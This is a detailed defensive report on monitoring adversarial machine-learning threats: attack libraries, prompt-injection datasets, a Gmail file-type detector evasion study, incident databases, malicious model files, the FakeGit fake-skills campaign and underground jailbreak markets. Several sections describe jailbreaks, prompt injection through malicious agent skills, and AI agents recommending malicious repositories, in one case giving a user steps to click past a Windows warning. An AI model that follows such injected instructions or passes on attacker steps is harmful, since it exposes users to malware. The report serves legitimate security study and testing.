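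Counterfit and Armory are tools for testing whole systems. Counterfit lets users run 82 attacks, many borrowed from other libraries, through one set of commands. The contractor Two Six Technologies built Armory for DARPA, the US defence research agency, to run attacks and defences under fixed conditions so that evaluators can compare the results.

Attackers of language models look for prompts that make the model misbehave. garak, from the chip company NVIDIA, is a scanner that sends a model prepared probes. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* compares it to nmap, a tool network administrators use to scan for open services, and lists prompt injection, jailbreaks and data leakage among the weaknesses it looks for. Microsoft (2024) released PyRIT, a framework in which testers build their own attacks, so that security staff and engineers could look for risks in generative AI systems.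 PyRIT has no fixed collection of probes like garak's, according to ai-era's *PyRIT*, a wiki on AI security tools. The tester chooses a goal, and PyRIT can then have another language model conduct the conversation.

| Library | Maker | Latest dated sign of maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | CleverHans Lab | Last change to the code in 2023 |
| Foolbox | Rauber, Brendel and Bethge | Last change in 2024; version 3.3.4 still the newest in June 2026 |
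| ART | IBM, now under the Linux Foundation | Version 1.20.1 in July 2025; last change in December 2025 |
| Counterfit | Microsoft | Last change in the first seven months of 2025 |
| garak | NVIDIA | Version 0.14.0 in February 2026 |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Version 0.11.0 in February 2026; 20 releases by May |

Most of the dates for the first four come from Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues' *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026). They examined 28 public tools, not including Armory, garak or PyRIT, and counted a project as active if its main code had changed in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Five projects were active, 22 were inactive, and the owner of the remaining one had made it read-only. The median project went inactive about 3.4 years after its first change, and an estimated 30% were still active after five years.

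ART was among the five, but the label may no longer apply. OpenTrain, a site that matches papers with their code, recorded in June 2026 that ART had last changed 180 days earlier. Projects' own descriptions are a poor guide to whether they are still being developed. The CleverHans introduction, as reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *CleverHans*, still calls the library "under continual development". NVIDIA also promises active updates on its *garak* page, and this claim is supported by a February 2026 release listed by AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security tools.

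Attackers can still use a library that is no longer maintained. Foolbox's developers last tested it with a long-outdated version of PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, but anyone can install that version alongside it. An outdated library is a bigger problem for defenders, who may trust a test that leaves out attacks from the last two years.

The most relevant library for the mail company is SecML Malware, which packages 15 attacks on malware classifiers. It is one of the less well-known of the five active libraries, so an analyst who watched only the popular projects would miss a new module there, which could well be the attack from the preprint.

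### Signals worth tracking

An analyst learns most from release notes. When maintainers add an attack module, more people can use the attack without understanding the paper behind it. ART 1.19.0, for example, added two evasion attacks, Steal Now Attack Later and Rescaling Auto Conjugate Gradient, according to *ART 1.19.0* on NewReleases, a service that republishes release notes. The analyst looks up what kind of model each attack targets and what access it needs, as she would for a paper.

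She also watches for attacks that now need less access. GitHub's *Releases* page for ART shows that version 1.17.0 added black-box membership inference without true labels. Membership inference tests whether a record was in a model's training data. An attacker who has a customer's record but doesn't know the correct answer for it can now try the attack with a packaged tool. A company that set this threat aside because outsiders lacked the labels should reassess it.

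New support for a type of model can expose systems that were hard to test before. NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* announces support for version 8 and later of YOLO, a family of models that find objects in pictures. This matters to a company that runs security cameras but not to one that filters mail. The release also dropped two old machine-learning frameworks and the attacks that existed only for them. Users can still get those attacks by installing earlier versions.

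Forks, the copies of a repository that others make to change it, are worth reading if they contain new work, such as support for a particular commercial product. The number of forks is a poor measure of new work, since many people copy a project and never alter it. ART had 1,283 forks in January 2026, and the analyst needs only those with changes that the original lacks.

Stars are a weaker signal. Users of GitHub, the site that hosts most of these projects, give a star by clicking a button, and older projects have had more time to collect them. Owotogbe and colleagues counted 6,402 stars for CleverHans and 242 for SecML Malware. CleverHans gained 221 of its stars in 2025, two years after its code last changed. PromptBench, a tool for testing language models, gained 1,386 in 2023, and its owner had made it read-only by January 2026. Owotogbe and colleagues treat star counts as signs of public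 interest and warn against reading them as evidence of practical use.

Downloads are a closer measure of use, but one company can generate thousands by having its test servers reinstall a package at every run. pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page showed 27,716 downloads of ART in 30 days in mid-2026, including automated traffic. More than a third of the previous quarter's downloads were of older versions. ecosyste.ms counted 13,827 downloads in a month for Foolbox, whose latest release was then over two years old.

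Neither figure counts criminals separately from students. A criminal can also download the library once and run it offline for years. If the number of new malicious users rose from 20 to 40 in a month, ART's count would rise from 27,716 to 27,736. A sudden jump is still worth investigating because it may follow a new release, a university course or a widely read tutorial.

Automatic monitors can also be misled when a project moves to a new repository. According to idvorkin-ai-tools, a developer's personal site, Microsoft archived PyRIT's old repository in March 2026 and continued the project in a new one. A program that watched only the old repository would have reported the project as abandoned.

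### Public prompt-injection datasets

Attack material for language models also circulates as public datasets of hostile and harmless prompts. Defenders use these datasets to train detectors and to measure how many attacks the detectors catch. Krawczyk and colleagues at the telecoms company Orange repeat the security company HiddenLayer's quality ratings for eleven of the datasets, so the two reports count as one assessment.

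| Rating | Number of datasets | Examples and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 4 | Short injections in seven European languages; 60,000 samples that separate injections from direct requests for harm |
| Use with caution | 2 | A large set in which some "harmless" prompts may draw toxic answers; 662 samples focused on political bias |
| Not recommended | 5 | 602,000 unlabelled samples from HackAPrompt; a repackaged copy of HackAPrompt with unreliable labels |

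The largest dataset, HackAPrompt, is among the five that HiddenLayer advises against. Its entries come from a public contest and show what players tried in order to win. MOSSCAP, another of the five, also comes from a game and repeats a narrow range of attacks. These datasets are useful for studying how people vary a trick, but they do not represent what a criminal would send to an email assistant.

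Bad labels distort test results. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 prompts marked harmless, but 30 of them are really injections. A perfect detector flags those 30 and appears to have a false-alarm rate of 3%, while a worse detector that flags none of the 1,000 appears to have a rate of 0%. Before choosing a product based on such figures, the company should check the labels on a random sample of the prompts by hand.

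It should also ask whether the vendor trained the detector on the same public data. If so, a high score may reflect memorised prompts. Repackaged datasets make this overlap hard to check, because the same prompt can appear in the training set under one dataset name and in the test set under another.

### The attack on Gmail's file-type detector

The closest published parallel to the mail company's problem is an experiment on Gmail. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked one model in Gmail's defences with permission from Google, where most of them worked.

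Gmail first compares an attachment with signatures of known malware. If it finds no match, file-type detectors determine which specialised scanner should examine the file. One of these detectors is a neural network called Magika. An attacker who makes Magika misclassify a PDF may get the file sent to a scanner not designed to check PDFs, without having to fool the PDF scanner.

Google had published Magika, and the production version used the same weights, so the researchers had white-box access. They tested 1,130 files, ten from each of the 113 types Magika recognised. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of any file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. The researchers adapted a public gradient method, first made for attacking language models, to choose which of those bytes to change.

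They first ignored whether the files still worked, and changing five bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases. They then tested seven common formats, including PDF, Word documents and JavaScript, and changed bytes only where the file would stay valid. Reaching 90% now took 13 bytes, and with no limit the attack always succeeded. Image attacks often fail on programs because the files must stay valid, but that requirement made this attack only slightly harder.

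The researchers also sent one malicious PDF, which common antivirus scanners did not recognise, through Gmail to another of their accounts. Gmail delivered it. They first had to remove the ".pdf" ending from its name, because Gmail appeared to send any file with that ending straight to the PDF scanner. Without the ending, the file still opened correctly on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, but on other systems the attacker might have to persuade the victim to restore it. The 90% is the rate at which Magika mistook the file type, and the paper reports only one successful delivery through Gmail.

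Google then needed a production model that attackers could not study by downloading the public one. Retraining from a different random starting point helped against an attacker with one substitute model, who succeeded only 35% of the time with ten changed bytes. An attacker who trained several substitutes and fooled them all together did much better. Secretly changing which bytes the model reads also failed, because an attacker who trained enough substitutes succeeded more than 90% of the time. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when the training examples had ten altered bytes, and to below 90% when they had fifteen.

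The defence Google adopted scrambles the bytes before the model processes them. It divides the 1,536 bytes into blocks of 16 and passes each block through one round of AES, a standard encryption method, with a secret key. Further rounds would hide more but also destroy the patterns the model uses. Attackers without the key train their substitute models on differently scrambled data, so attacks developed on those models transfer poorly to Google's.

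| Model under attack | Attacker's resources | Bytes changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, files need not work | The model itself | 5 | 90% |
| Original, files stay valid | The model itself | 13 | 90% |
| Retrained | One substitute | 10 | 35% |
| With secret scrambling | 512 substitutes | 50 | 20% |

The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. The defence makes the public model much less useful to an attacker, but the real system can still be evaded. Someone who obtained the key, or could send the real system a very large number of test files, might still get through. Nasr and colleagues also admit that the number of changed bytes is an imperfect measure of effort, since a malware author can alter thousands of bytes as easily as fifty.

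They released the defence code but withheld the attack code. The method was already public, so imitators mainly had to work out which bytes they could safely change in each format. It is doubtful that criminals would take that trouble, as the paper acknowledges very few known cases of real attackers using gradients. The mail company's most urgent task is to find out whether any part of its filter is a published model with unchanged weights.

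### Running a library against one's own filter

The company can use a library to test whether its own system is exposed, which it can't learn from outside sources. Engineers set up an isolated copy of the whole filter for this, as they would to test code from a paper. Well-known libraries require the same caution. releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists a critical flaw in ART up to version 1.20.1, in which one component loads model files unsafely, so a malicious file could run its own code.

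They wrap the model and choose, say, 200 harmful files that the filter currently blocks, since files it already misses would inflate the success rate. They start with a white-box attack, which gives the worst case, and then repeat the test with only what a sender would have, perhaps 50 messages and a record of which ones bounced. As a comparison, they make random changes of the same size. If these work almost as well as the attack, even an unskilled attacker could get past the filter.

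The engineers then test all 200 altered files. Suppose 120 fool the model, 70 of those still run in a test environment, and 12 of those 70 pass the complete filter. The library reports a success rate of 60%, but the rate that matters to customers is 12 out of 200, or 6%. The engineers can also check which part of the filter stopped the other 58 files that ran. If it was mostly the signature check, the company should hesitate before replacing that check with a second model.

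If none of 200 representative files gets through, the attack's true success rate could still be about 1.5%, since at that rate all 200 would fail about 5% of the time ($0.985^{200} \approx 0.05$). A broken attack would also produce no successes. The engineers can check for this by raising $\varepsilon$. An attack that may change the input without limit should eventually succeed, so if the success rate stays at zero, the fault is probably in the test.

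Language models need a different procedure, because the instructions, filters and tools around a model affect the outcome. If the company offers an assistant that summarises mail, its engineers can start with a quick check of the model alone, using garak. To test for prompt injection, they then send the assistant real messages with a harmless hidden instruction, such as to include a certain word in the summary, and count how often the word appears. They repeat each message because the result may vary from one attempt to the next. According to AppSec Santa, PyRIT can automate such trials against any system it can reach through an interface. Microsoft, quoted by SecurityWeek, says PyRIT is "not a replacement for manual red teaming" but helps show testers where to look more closely.

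For every run, the team records the date, the settings, the exact model, and the versions of the library and its dependencies. It can then repeat the test after retraining the filter or when a release adds a relevant attack, and tell whether a different result comes from the filter or the tool.

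## Databases of flaws and incidents, and malicious model files

The mail company can run an attack library against a copy of its filter to learn whether an attack would work there. This test doesn't show whether anyone has used such an attack on a real victim, so the analyst can look for that in four public records of flaws and incidents. Each has its own rule for what belongs in it, so a single attack may appear in several of them or in none.

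### What each record contains

| Record | What counts as an entry | Who submits it | Who checks it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS case studies | An attack on an AI system, by criminals or by researchers | Companies, researchers and MITRE's own staff | MITRE | 57 case studies |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | A weakness in a model, dataset or system, including bias and poor performance | Outside contributors | The alliance that runs it | 40 vulnerabilities, 10 reports |
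| AI Incident Database | An alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system | Anyone, usually from press reports | The database's editors | 1,366 incidents from 5,499 reports |
| CVE | A flaw in a particular software product | Researchers and manufacturers | The organisation that issues the number, often the manufacturer | No separate total for AI |

The ATLAS total comes from EC-Council, which certifies security professionals and gave the figure in August 2026. It is consistent with MITRE's own numbers. MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) lists 15 case studies, the September 2025 release from MITRE has 33, and Cunningham and Dotter report that a project phase ending in April 2026 added more than 20. EC-Council counts 170 techniques, while the May data file from MITRE (2026) has 101, probably because EC-Council includes sub-techniques.

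Sites copy such counts from one another. According to the *MITRE ATLAS* page on the wiki ai-era, its version numbers and technique counts come mainly from a vendor, Vectra AI, and readers should check them with MITRE. The two sites therefore count as one source for these figures.

AVID has few entries, and not all of them involve attacks, although it sounds closest to what the analyst wants. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance runs it, and contributors submit the entries. In March 2026, Krawczyk and colleagues found 13 vulnerabilities from 2022, 27 from 2023 and none from later years, plus ten reports of concrete cases, two of them from 2025. With only ten reports in four years, the analyst can conclude almost nothing from an attack's absence from AVID. The entries are sorted under security, ethics and performance. One of the 2025 reports concerns a public model that rates the tone of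 English sentences and gave biased ratings to a neutral sentence about the country where a film was shot. According to the report, the finding comes from a March 2022 tweet. A company that uses the model to sort customer reviews should know about the flaw, but no attacker was involved.

CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the general numbering system for software flaws. A record names a product and usually the affected versions, so customers know what to update. For AI software, the records mostly describe ordinary programming errors. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) examined 854 machine-learning repositories and found denial of service, improper input validation and buffer overflows most often. The dependencies behind the most severe flaws included the Linux kernel and the text editor vim, neither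 of which is specific to AI.

A weakness in a model's judgement fits this system badly because the manufacturer can't always name a version that fixes it. Retraining may stop one jailbreak and leave its variants working. Krawczyk and colleagues note that there is still no widely accepted standard for classifying AI weaknesses. Some do receive CVE numbers, including one in a spam filter from the security company Proofpoint, which was vulnerable to attacks that used a copy of its model. The mail company should follow CVE alerts for every library that opens an attachment before the model sees it, but it shouldn't expect an alert when somebody finds a new way to evade malware classifiers.

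### Why most AI incidents are not attacks

The AI Incident Database is by far the largest of the collections devoted to AI. The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains it to help people avoid repeating past harms. Krawczyk and colleagues mention a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, a trading algorithm that caused a sudden market crash, and a face-recognition system that contributed to a wrongful arrest. In each case, the system failed or people relied on it too much, and nobody had tried to make it fail.

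Such cases dominate because of the database's rules for entries. One of the classification schemes it uses, the CSET AI Harm Taxonomy, requires an entity that suffered harm, a harmful event, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm, but it doesn't require an attacker. Even deliberate harms often involve using AI against a person, as in a deepfake scam, rather than attacking an AI system.

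The database has optional fields for attacker intent, but Krawczyk and colleagues report that contributors fill them in inconsistently, and most entries contain only basic information such as the title, the date and the alleged deployer. Filtering on intent would therefore miss unlabelled attacks, so the analyst has to search the descriptions and read the results.

Foundjem and colleagues give a rough idea of what such a search yields. They assembled 93 threats to machine-learning systems: 12 from the AI Incident Database, 26 from ATLAS and 55 from scientific papers. A language model extracted much of the detail from the papers, and some of the results need checking. For example, the study describes GPT-2 as a convolutional neural network, a type mostly used for images, but GPT-2 is a language model with a different architecture. More importantly, the 55 threats from papers reflect what researchers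 have written about.

She should also avoid counting reports, because a fatal car accident attracts far more press coverage than an evaded mail filter. The 5,499 reports average about four per incident. Krawczyk and colleagues repeat a claim that an "ATLAS AI Model Vulnerabilities Dataset" recorded 500 adversarial attacks. The dataset can't be a list of ATLAS case studies, because ATLAS has never had more than a few dozen.

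### How many ATLAS cases involved real attackers

ATLAS contains only attacks on AI systems, but not all of them show what criminals do. According to MITRE (2023), it draws on observations of real attacks and on "realistic demonstrations" by red teams and security groups. Two other sources describe it less carefully. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* calls its case studies "real attacks on real systems, not hypotheticals", and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* also says that they document real-world attacks.

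Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, examined how many cases would count as real if "real" required a malicious attacker and a victim outside academia. They started with the ATLAS list, dropped cases that had no other detailed documentation or relied on human effort alone, and added well-known papers that claimed to show practical attacks. This gave them eight cases.

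They checked each case for six possible problems. Three concern whether the attack makes sense: the attacker may have an easier way to reach his goal, the attack may not achieve what a real attacker wants, or ordinary security measures may be able to stop most of it. The other three concern who carried it out. Some attacks took place only in an academic setting with prepared data. In others, academics attacked realistic or production systems without malice. In the rest, outsiders found a weakness and reported it to the victim, who fixed it.

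| Case | Who was behind it | What limits it as evidence of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Text from an allow-list added to malware to fool Cylance's antivirus product | Outsiders who reported it | No confirmed criminal use |
| Copying a translation service | Academics | Covered one language pair, while such services support over 100 languages |
| Face-recognition data and code left open on the web | Outsiders who reported it | Created a chance for an attack |
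| A printed pattern on a hat to prevent face recognition | Academics | The pattern itself attracts attention |
| Copying Proofpoint's spam filter to find messages it would miss | Outsiders who reported it | Other parts of the filter still worked |
| Fooling a Chinese tax office's face check | Criminals | Stronger identity checks would have prevented much of it |
| Bing copying Google's search results | A competitor, according to Google | Microsoft denied it |
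| A sound that fools speaker recognition | Academics | Needed a known room and a set distance from the microphone |

All but two of the eight cases, the tax office and the search results, have at least one of the problems concerning who carried out the attack. Google said it had caught Bing copying its search results, but Microsoft disputed this, and Raff and colleagues note that neither company needed machine learning for it. The tax fraud is therefore the only clear case of malice. The criminals stole photographs of other people, used deepfakes to imitate a live face, and issued false invoices worth $77 million. MITRE (2023) uses the same fraud as its example to show that real attacks are happening, but doesn't name the country, so an analyst who read both documents might easily count it twice.

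The one-in-eight figure doesn't measure the share of malicious cases in ATLAS, because Raff and colleagues left out some deliberate and successful attacks. They excluded the one on Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, because the Twitter users who taught it to write racist messages did so by hand. Criminals may also have used some weaknesses before outsiders reported them. Cylance sold its product to home users, so anyone could study it at leisure, and Raff and colleagues consider a more robust model one of the few workable defences. The Proofpoint case is more relevant to the mail company. The researchers built their copy of the filter from information it added to messages, so the company should check what its own filter adds.

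Raff and colleagues care about the number of real attacks because it helps to decide whether a company should pay for a robust model, one trained to resist altered inputs. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy it loses when made robust, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles other inputs. If all errors cost the same, and training costs nothing extra, the two models break even when

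$$pA=z$$

Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Google's file-type detector from 99% to 97%. With those figures, about 2% of all files would have to be attacks before the robust version was worth having. But a missed attack may cost far more than a quarantined invoice, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. If it costs 100 times as much, the threshold falls to about one attack in 5,000 files. The company can't calculate its own $p$ from any of the four databases, because none of them records how many inputs a system received.

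### What later ATLAS cases add

ATLAS has more than tripled in size since October 2021, and many of the recent additions concern AI agents. Researchers still contribute a large part of it, including all the cases in MITRE's OpenClaw investigation.

Vendors also submit their own findings, and the wording can make it hard to tell whether there was a victim. Trend Micro, a security company, says its case is based on "a real-world data poisoning attack" against a model stored in the cloud. It found more than 8,000 exposed registries (stores from which companies load packaged software), and 70% of them let outsiders change the contents. It also found 1,453 AI models that attackers could have exploited. These figures show that many companies were open to attack, but not how many were attacked.

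Other additions do involve real attackers. For example, ai-era names SesameOp, malware whose operators used an OpenAI service to pass commands to infected computers. The service worked as intended, and the victims were the computers' owners. By contrast, MITRE covers an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure in the October 2026 release of its ATT&CK catalogue. An intruder's use of AI can therefore appear in either catalogue. AI companies also publish their own cases, such as the 832 accounts that Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed.

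The analyst can't settle the matter with ATLAS's maturity labels either, because they describe techniques rather than cases. For each new case she has to record who carried it out, whether the system's owner had agreed to it, and which system failed. On that basis, the newer cases strengthen the evidence that criminals attack the software, accounts and add-ons around AI models, but they add much less evidence that criminals use the kind of optimised evasion described in the mail company's preprint.

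### Malicious code in model files

Attackers can reach the people who build AI systems by offering them a free model. A trained model consists of numbers, called weights, and a description of how to arrange them. Many Python programs save models in a format called pickle. A pickle file contains steps for rebuilding the saved object, and the program that opens the file carries them out. These steps can call other functions on the computer, so an attacker can add a harmful step that runs as soon as somebody loads the file, with that person's access rights and before the model has processed any input. PyTorch's usual file format contains a pickle, so it has the same weakness.

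The security company ReversingLabs found malicious model files on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce its evidence, which covers two repositories. For each, ReversingLabs gives the hashes of a PyTorch file and a pickle file, and it also gives one network address associated with the files.

The Hugging Face files do harm through their code, however good the model's predictions are, whereas the poisoning attacks in earlier sections put the harmful behaviour in the weights, and the file may contain no suspicious code. A scanner that looks for dangerous function calls may find malicious code, but it can't detect poisoned weights. Engineers can avoid much of the danger from code by choosing a format such as safetensors, which stores weights without executable steps, and can open any other files on an isolated machine.

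Krawczyk and colleagues consider some of the reports on malicious models reliable but call the coverage very limited. They cite the security company NSFOCUS, which examined nine malicious models from one Hugging Face user and looked up four network addresses. One address had a record of botnet activity from 2017 to 2019, and another had a record of malicious activity on two days in 2022. Both belonged to a commercial hosting company, which can give an address to a new customer at any time. The other two belonged to research networks in Sri Lanka and South Korea and had no recorded attacks. An analyst couldn't tell from the addresses alone whether criminals had broken into machines there or students were running an experiment.

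### FakeGit

There is far more evidence of malice in fake AI tools. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) describes FakeGit, a campaign of about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories under some 6,600 accounts. About 1,400 were related to AI. More than 800 of those posed as *skills*, packages that teach an AI agent to do a task, or as MCP servers, connectors that let an agent use other software. Island, which sells a browser for companies, dates the peak of the AI-related wave to April 2026.

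The attackers copied a known project or invented one, and gave the account a convincing name. One name differed from a real developer's by a single character. They instructed visitors to download and run a ZIP file containing a malware loader called SmartLoader, which then installed StealC, a program that steals passwords and active browser sessions. They presented one repository as a way to connect agents to Databricks, a data platform that many companies use, but its ZIP file contained no connector.

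Island found more than 600 listings for these repositories in public directories of AI tools. It couldn't establish whether the attackers had submitted them or the directories had collected them automatically. Some directories also reproduced the attackers' instructions, including the download link.

The attackers also reached users through AI agents. Island asked Claude Code for a free skill that writes film-style prompts, and the agent found both a legitimate repository and a malicious one. In one run it recommended the legitimate one but also gave the malicious one's installation steps as an alternative, including advice to click past a Windows warning. In other runs it looked more closely and refused to recommend the malicious repository. Gemini and ChatGPT both put a malicious repository first when asked for a free connector to the retailer Walmart. These examples show that agents can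 make this mistake, but Island doesn't report how many runs it made, so the error rate is unknown.

The FakeGit campaign mostly attacked people's computers, using AI as bait. ITPro's *Hackers are using GitHub to push fake ChatGPT and Claude apps* quotes the security company Check Point on a similar campaign, saying that criminals can attack the trust around AI "without ever attacking the AI itself". FakeGit becomes an attack on an AI system when an agent accepts the attackers' instructions as genuine documentation.

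*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports that many malicious skills hijack agents through prompt injection, which ordinary malware scanners often can't detect. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites two earlier findings about skills for OpenClaw. Bitdefender judged about 17% of the skills it analysed in the first weeks to be malicious, and Koi Security documented 341 malicious ones. The two companies may have counted some of the same skills.

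Island's largest number, more than 14 million downloads, covers about 200 repositories from the whole campaign, and Island doesn't say how many of them were related to AI. Automated programs may account for some of the downloads, and a download doesn't necessarily mean that a computer was infected. On the other hand, thousands of the campaign's repositories kept the ZIP file where GitHub publishes no download count.

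Much of the press coverage adds no independent evidence. Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026) restates Island's findings. Its later article, *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, repeats the 7,600 figure and attributes the campaign to an actor called Water Kurita. However, the security company Netskope studied SmartLoader independently. According to Help Net Security's *AI developers targeted via trojanized GitHub repositories* (2026), Netskope found cloned repositories with AI-related lures that delivered the same loader. This supports Island's account of the method, but the 7,600 figure still comes only from Island.

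### Recognising a file by its hash

Island published hashes of the malicious ZIP files. A hash is a short value computed from every byte of a file. Identical files have the same hash, but changing a single byte produces a completely different one. Island advises companies to keep an inventory of the AI tools they use, including the source, version and hash of each package. When somebody publishes a new list of malicious files, a company can search its inventory within minutes. A match with a confirmed malicious file is very strong evidence that the company's file is malicious, but a file without a match may be malicious and too new to be listed.

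Attackers can easily produce new files. Netskope also describes two features of SmartLoader that make single indicators less useful. The attackers split the malware across several files, none of which looks harmful when scanned alone. They also store their server's address on a public blockchain, where every infected computer looks it up, and enter a new address if a company blocks the old one.

Island found that file names varied across the campaign, but the ZIP files still combined a small launcher, a program that runs scripts, and a script disguised as something harmless, such as a text file. A rule that looks for this combination can recognise packages with new hashes. Such a rule would probably miss a campaign like TrojanPony, which the Hindi news site ABP Live describes in *AI Coding Tools के नाम पर साइबर ठगी*. The fake skills in that campaign worked as advertised but also carried malware.

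A *similarity hash* gives similar files similar values, so it can find altered copies. Krawczyk and colleagues suggest adapting two methods from malware analysis. TLSH summarises how often short patterns of bytes occur in a file. LZJD breaks each file into pieces, much as a compression program does, and measures how many pieces two files share. For models, Krawczyk and colleagues also describe *deep hashing*, in which a neural network turns features such as the weights or the architecture into a short binary code. This code serves as a fingerprint that should change little if somebody retrains the model slightly.

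To compare two binary codes, a program counts the positions in which they differ. This number is the Hamming distance. Suppose a known malicious model has the first code below, and a newly uploaded model has the second:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known model | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| New model | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Different? | | | | yes | | | yes | |

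The Hamming distance is 2, so the company will look at this model if it investigates every model within a distance of 2. An exact comparison would have found no match.

Eight bits are far too few in practice. Of the 256 possible codes, 37 lie within a distance of 2 of any given code: the code itself, 8 that differ in one position, and 28 that differ in two. If unrelated models had random codes, about 14% of them would cause a false alarm. With 64 bits and a proportional limit of 16 differing positions, the rate would fall to about one in 26,000. But real codes aren't random, because developers publish many harmless variants of the same popular models, and the codes of those variants would cluster together.

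An attacker can add a few lines of harmful code to a popular model, such as one on Hugging Face, without changing its weights. The weight fingerprint then still matches the harmless original, so scanners need to examine the code separately. Krawczyk and colleagues list designing and testing indicators for AI files as future work, so a company shouldn't assume that methods developed for malware will work equally well on models.

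All these indicators depend on an example that somebody has already caught. If an attacker tried to evade the mail filter by altering a few bytes of a known malicious PDF, similarity hashing could help, since the new file would still resemble the old one. It would not help if the attacker started with uncatalogued malware or added so much harmless content that the resemblance disappeared.

Jailbreaks are even harder to detect, because an attacker can word the same request in countless ways. A translation may share hardly any characters with the original, and a harmless question may differ from a harmful one by a single word. Matching text against stored prompts or templates can catch people who copy them. To catch a jailbreak that uses a new method, a detector has to assess what the text is meant to make the model do, and an attacker can try to fool that detector too.

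## Underground advertisements and what tests of the products show

An attack gets into a database only after somebody has noticed it. Criminals' advertisements can appear earlier, because sellers have to describe their products before anyone buys them, but sellers also have good reason to exaggerate. The mail company's analyst can take an advertisement as evidence that somebody is offering a product. To learn whether the product works, she depends on the few investigators who have bought or tested such products or read their leaked code.

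### What is for sale, and which system it attacks

Sellers label products "AI" that have little in common, so it helps to sort them by which system must fail for each one to work.

| Goods | System that has to fail | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts and tutorials | A language model's safeguards | The provider, then whoever the buyer attacks |
| Stolen AI accounts and API keys (passwords that let a program use a model) | Login and billing controls | The account's owner, who gets the bill |
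| Access built on free trials | The provider's sign-up checks | The provider |
| Deepfake tools for identity checks | A face-verification system | The bank or agency that relies on it |
| "Uncensored" chatbots | None, or the safeguards of a commercial model behind the product | People who receive the phishing messages or malware |

The security company Kaspersky found 249 offers to share or sell jailbreaks in 2023, according to CNews' *Специалисты Kaspersky Digital Footprint Intelligence обнаружили в даркнете почти 3000 сообщений* (2024). Bitsight, which monitors criminal forums, says the early posts were noisy and unverified, and that the prompts often didn't work. Its researchers later saw users trying prompts on several models and automating the retries.

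The tools for defeating face verification come closest to the attacks in research papers, because people buy them to deceive a biometric system. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) lists face swaps, fake selfies, forged documents and software that feeds an app a prepared video instead of the camera's picture. Buyers want bank accounts they would otherwise be refused, for instance to launder money. The report reproduces an advertisement for a bypass service but describes no test of one, so it doesn't show how often these services succeed. A bank could measure their success rate on its own system by having staff act as impostors.

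The "uncensored" chatbots are harder to classify as attacks on AI systems. Their sellers promise to answer any request. Some also advertise connections to tools that send e-mail, scan websites or check stolen card numbers, according to Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models*. Customers mostly use these chatbots and tools against other people. But some sellers pass the customer's request to a commercial model together with a jailbreak, so the product works only when it bypasses the provider's safeguards. Others run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on their own server and don't attack any AI system. Sellers rarely disclose in their advertisements which method they use, so analysts often can't classify a chatbot until somebody has investigated how it works.

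### Where people trade

Open Measures, which tracks threats across social platforms, found that people in the jailbreak trade use each platform for a different purpose, according to IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*. They discover jailbreaks on 4chan, an anonymous message board, develop them together on Discord, a group-chat service, and sell them on Telegram, a messaging app. They advertise on X, formerly Twitter, with links to the Discord groups. Ryan Aliapoulios, who wrote the study, calls this last part "more a subjective interpretation than a data one".

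An analyst who reads only Telegram would see finished products and miss how people developed them. She also can't assume that everyone she reads about is a criminal, because breaking a provider's rules is often legal and hobbyists use the same places. Some of the activity is public. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 513 open-source projects that turn the free version of a chatbot or coding assistant into a service other programs can use. Of these projects, 93% date from 2026. Of the 62 AI services whose terms the researchers could examine, 58 explicitly forbid at least one of the practices involved, such as automated access or account sharing.

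### The Malla study

The most thorough study of the products behind the advertisements is *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), which covers the first year of this market. The researchers collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums, dating from 30 November 2022 to 12 October 2023. They searched with 145 keywords related to language models, used GPT-4 to filter the results, and checked the remainder by hand. Only 25 listings offered a malicious service built on a language model, which the researchers call a "Malla". These listings came from 11 sellers and advertised 14 services. A later study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), narrowed 16,106 listings from three forums to 32, of which 12 offered no product and instead explained how to run uncensored models at home. In both studies about one listing in 500 was relevant, so the number of keyword matches does not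 show how many products exist.

Lin and colleagues then tried to obtain the 14 services. They always asked for a free copy first. They got two that way and bought seven more. The seller of DarkBERT became suspicious of their questions and turned them down. WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT accepted payment and never sent access, and other customers complained on the forums that WormGPT had done the same to them. The study therefore contains no test of WormGPT, the best-known name at the time.

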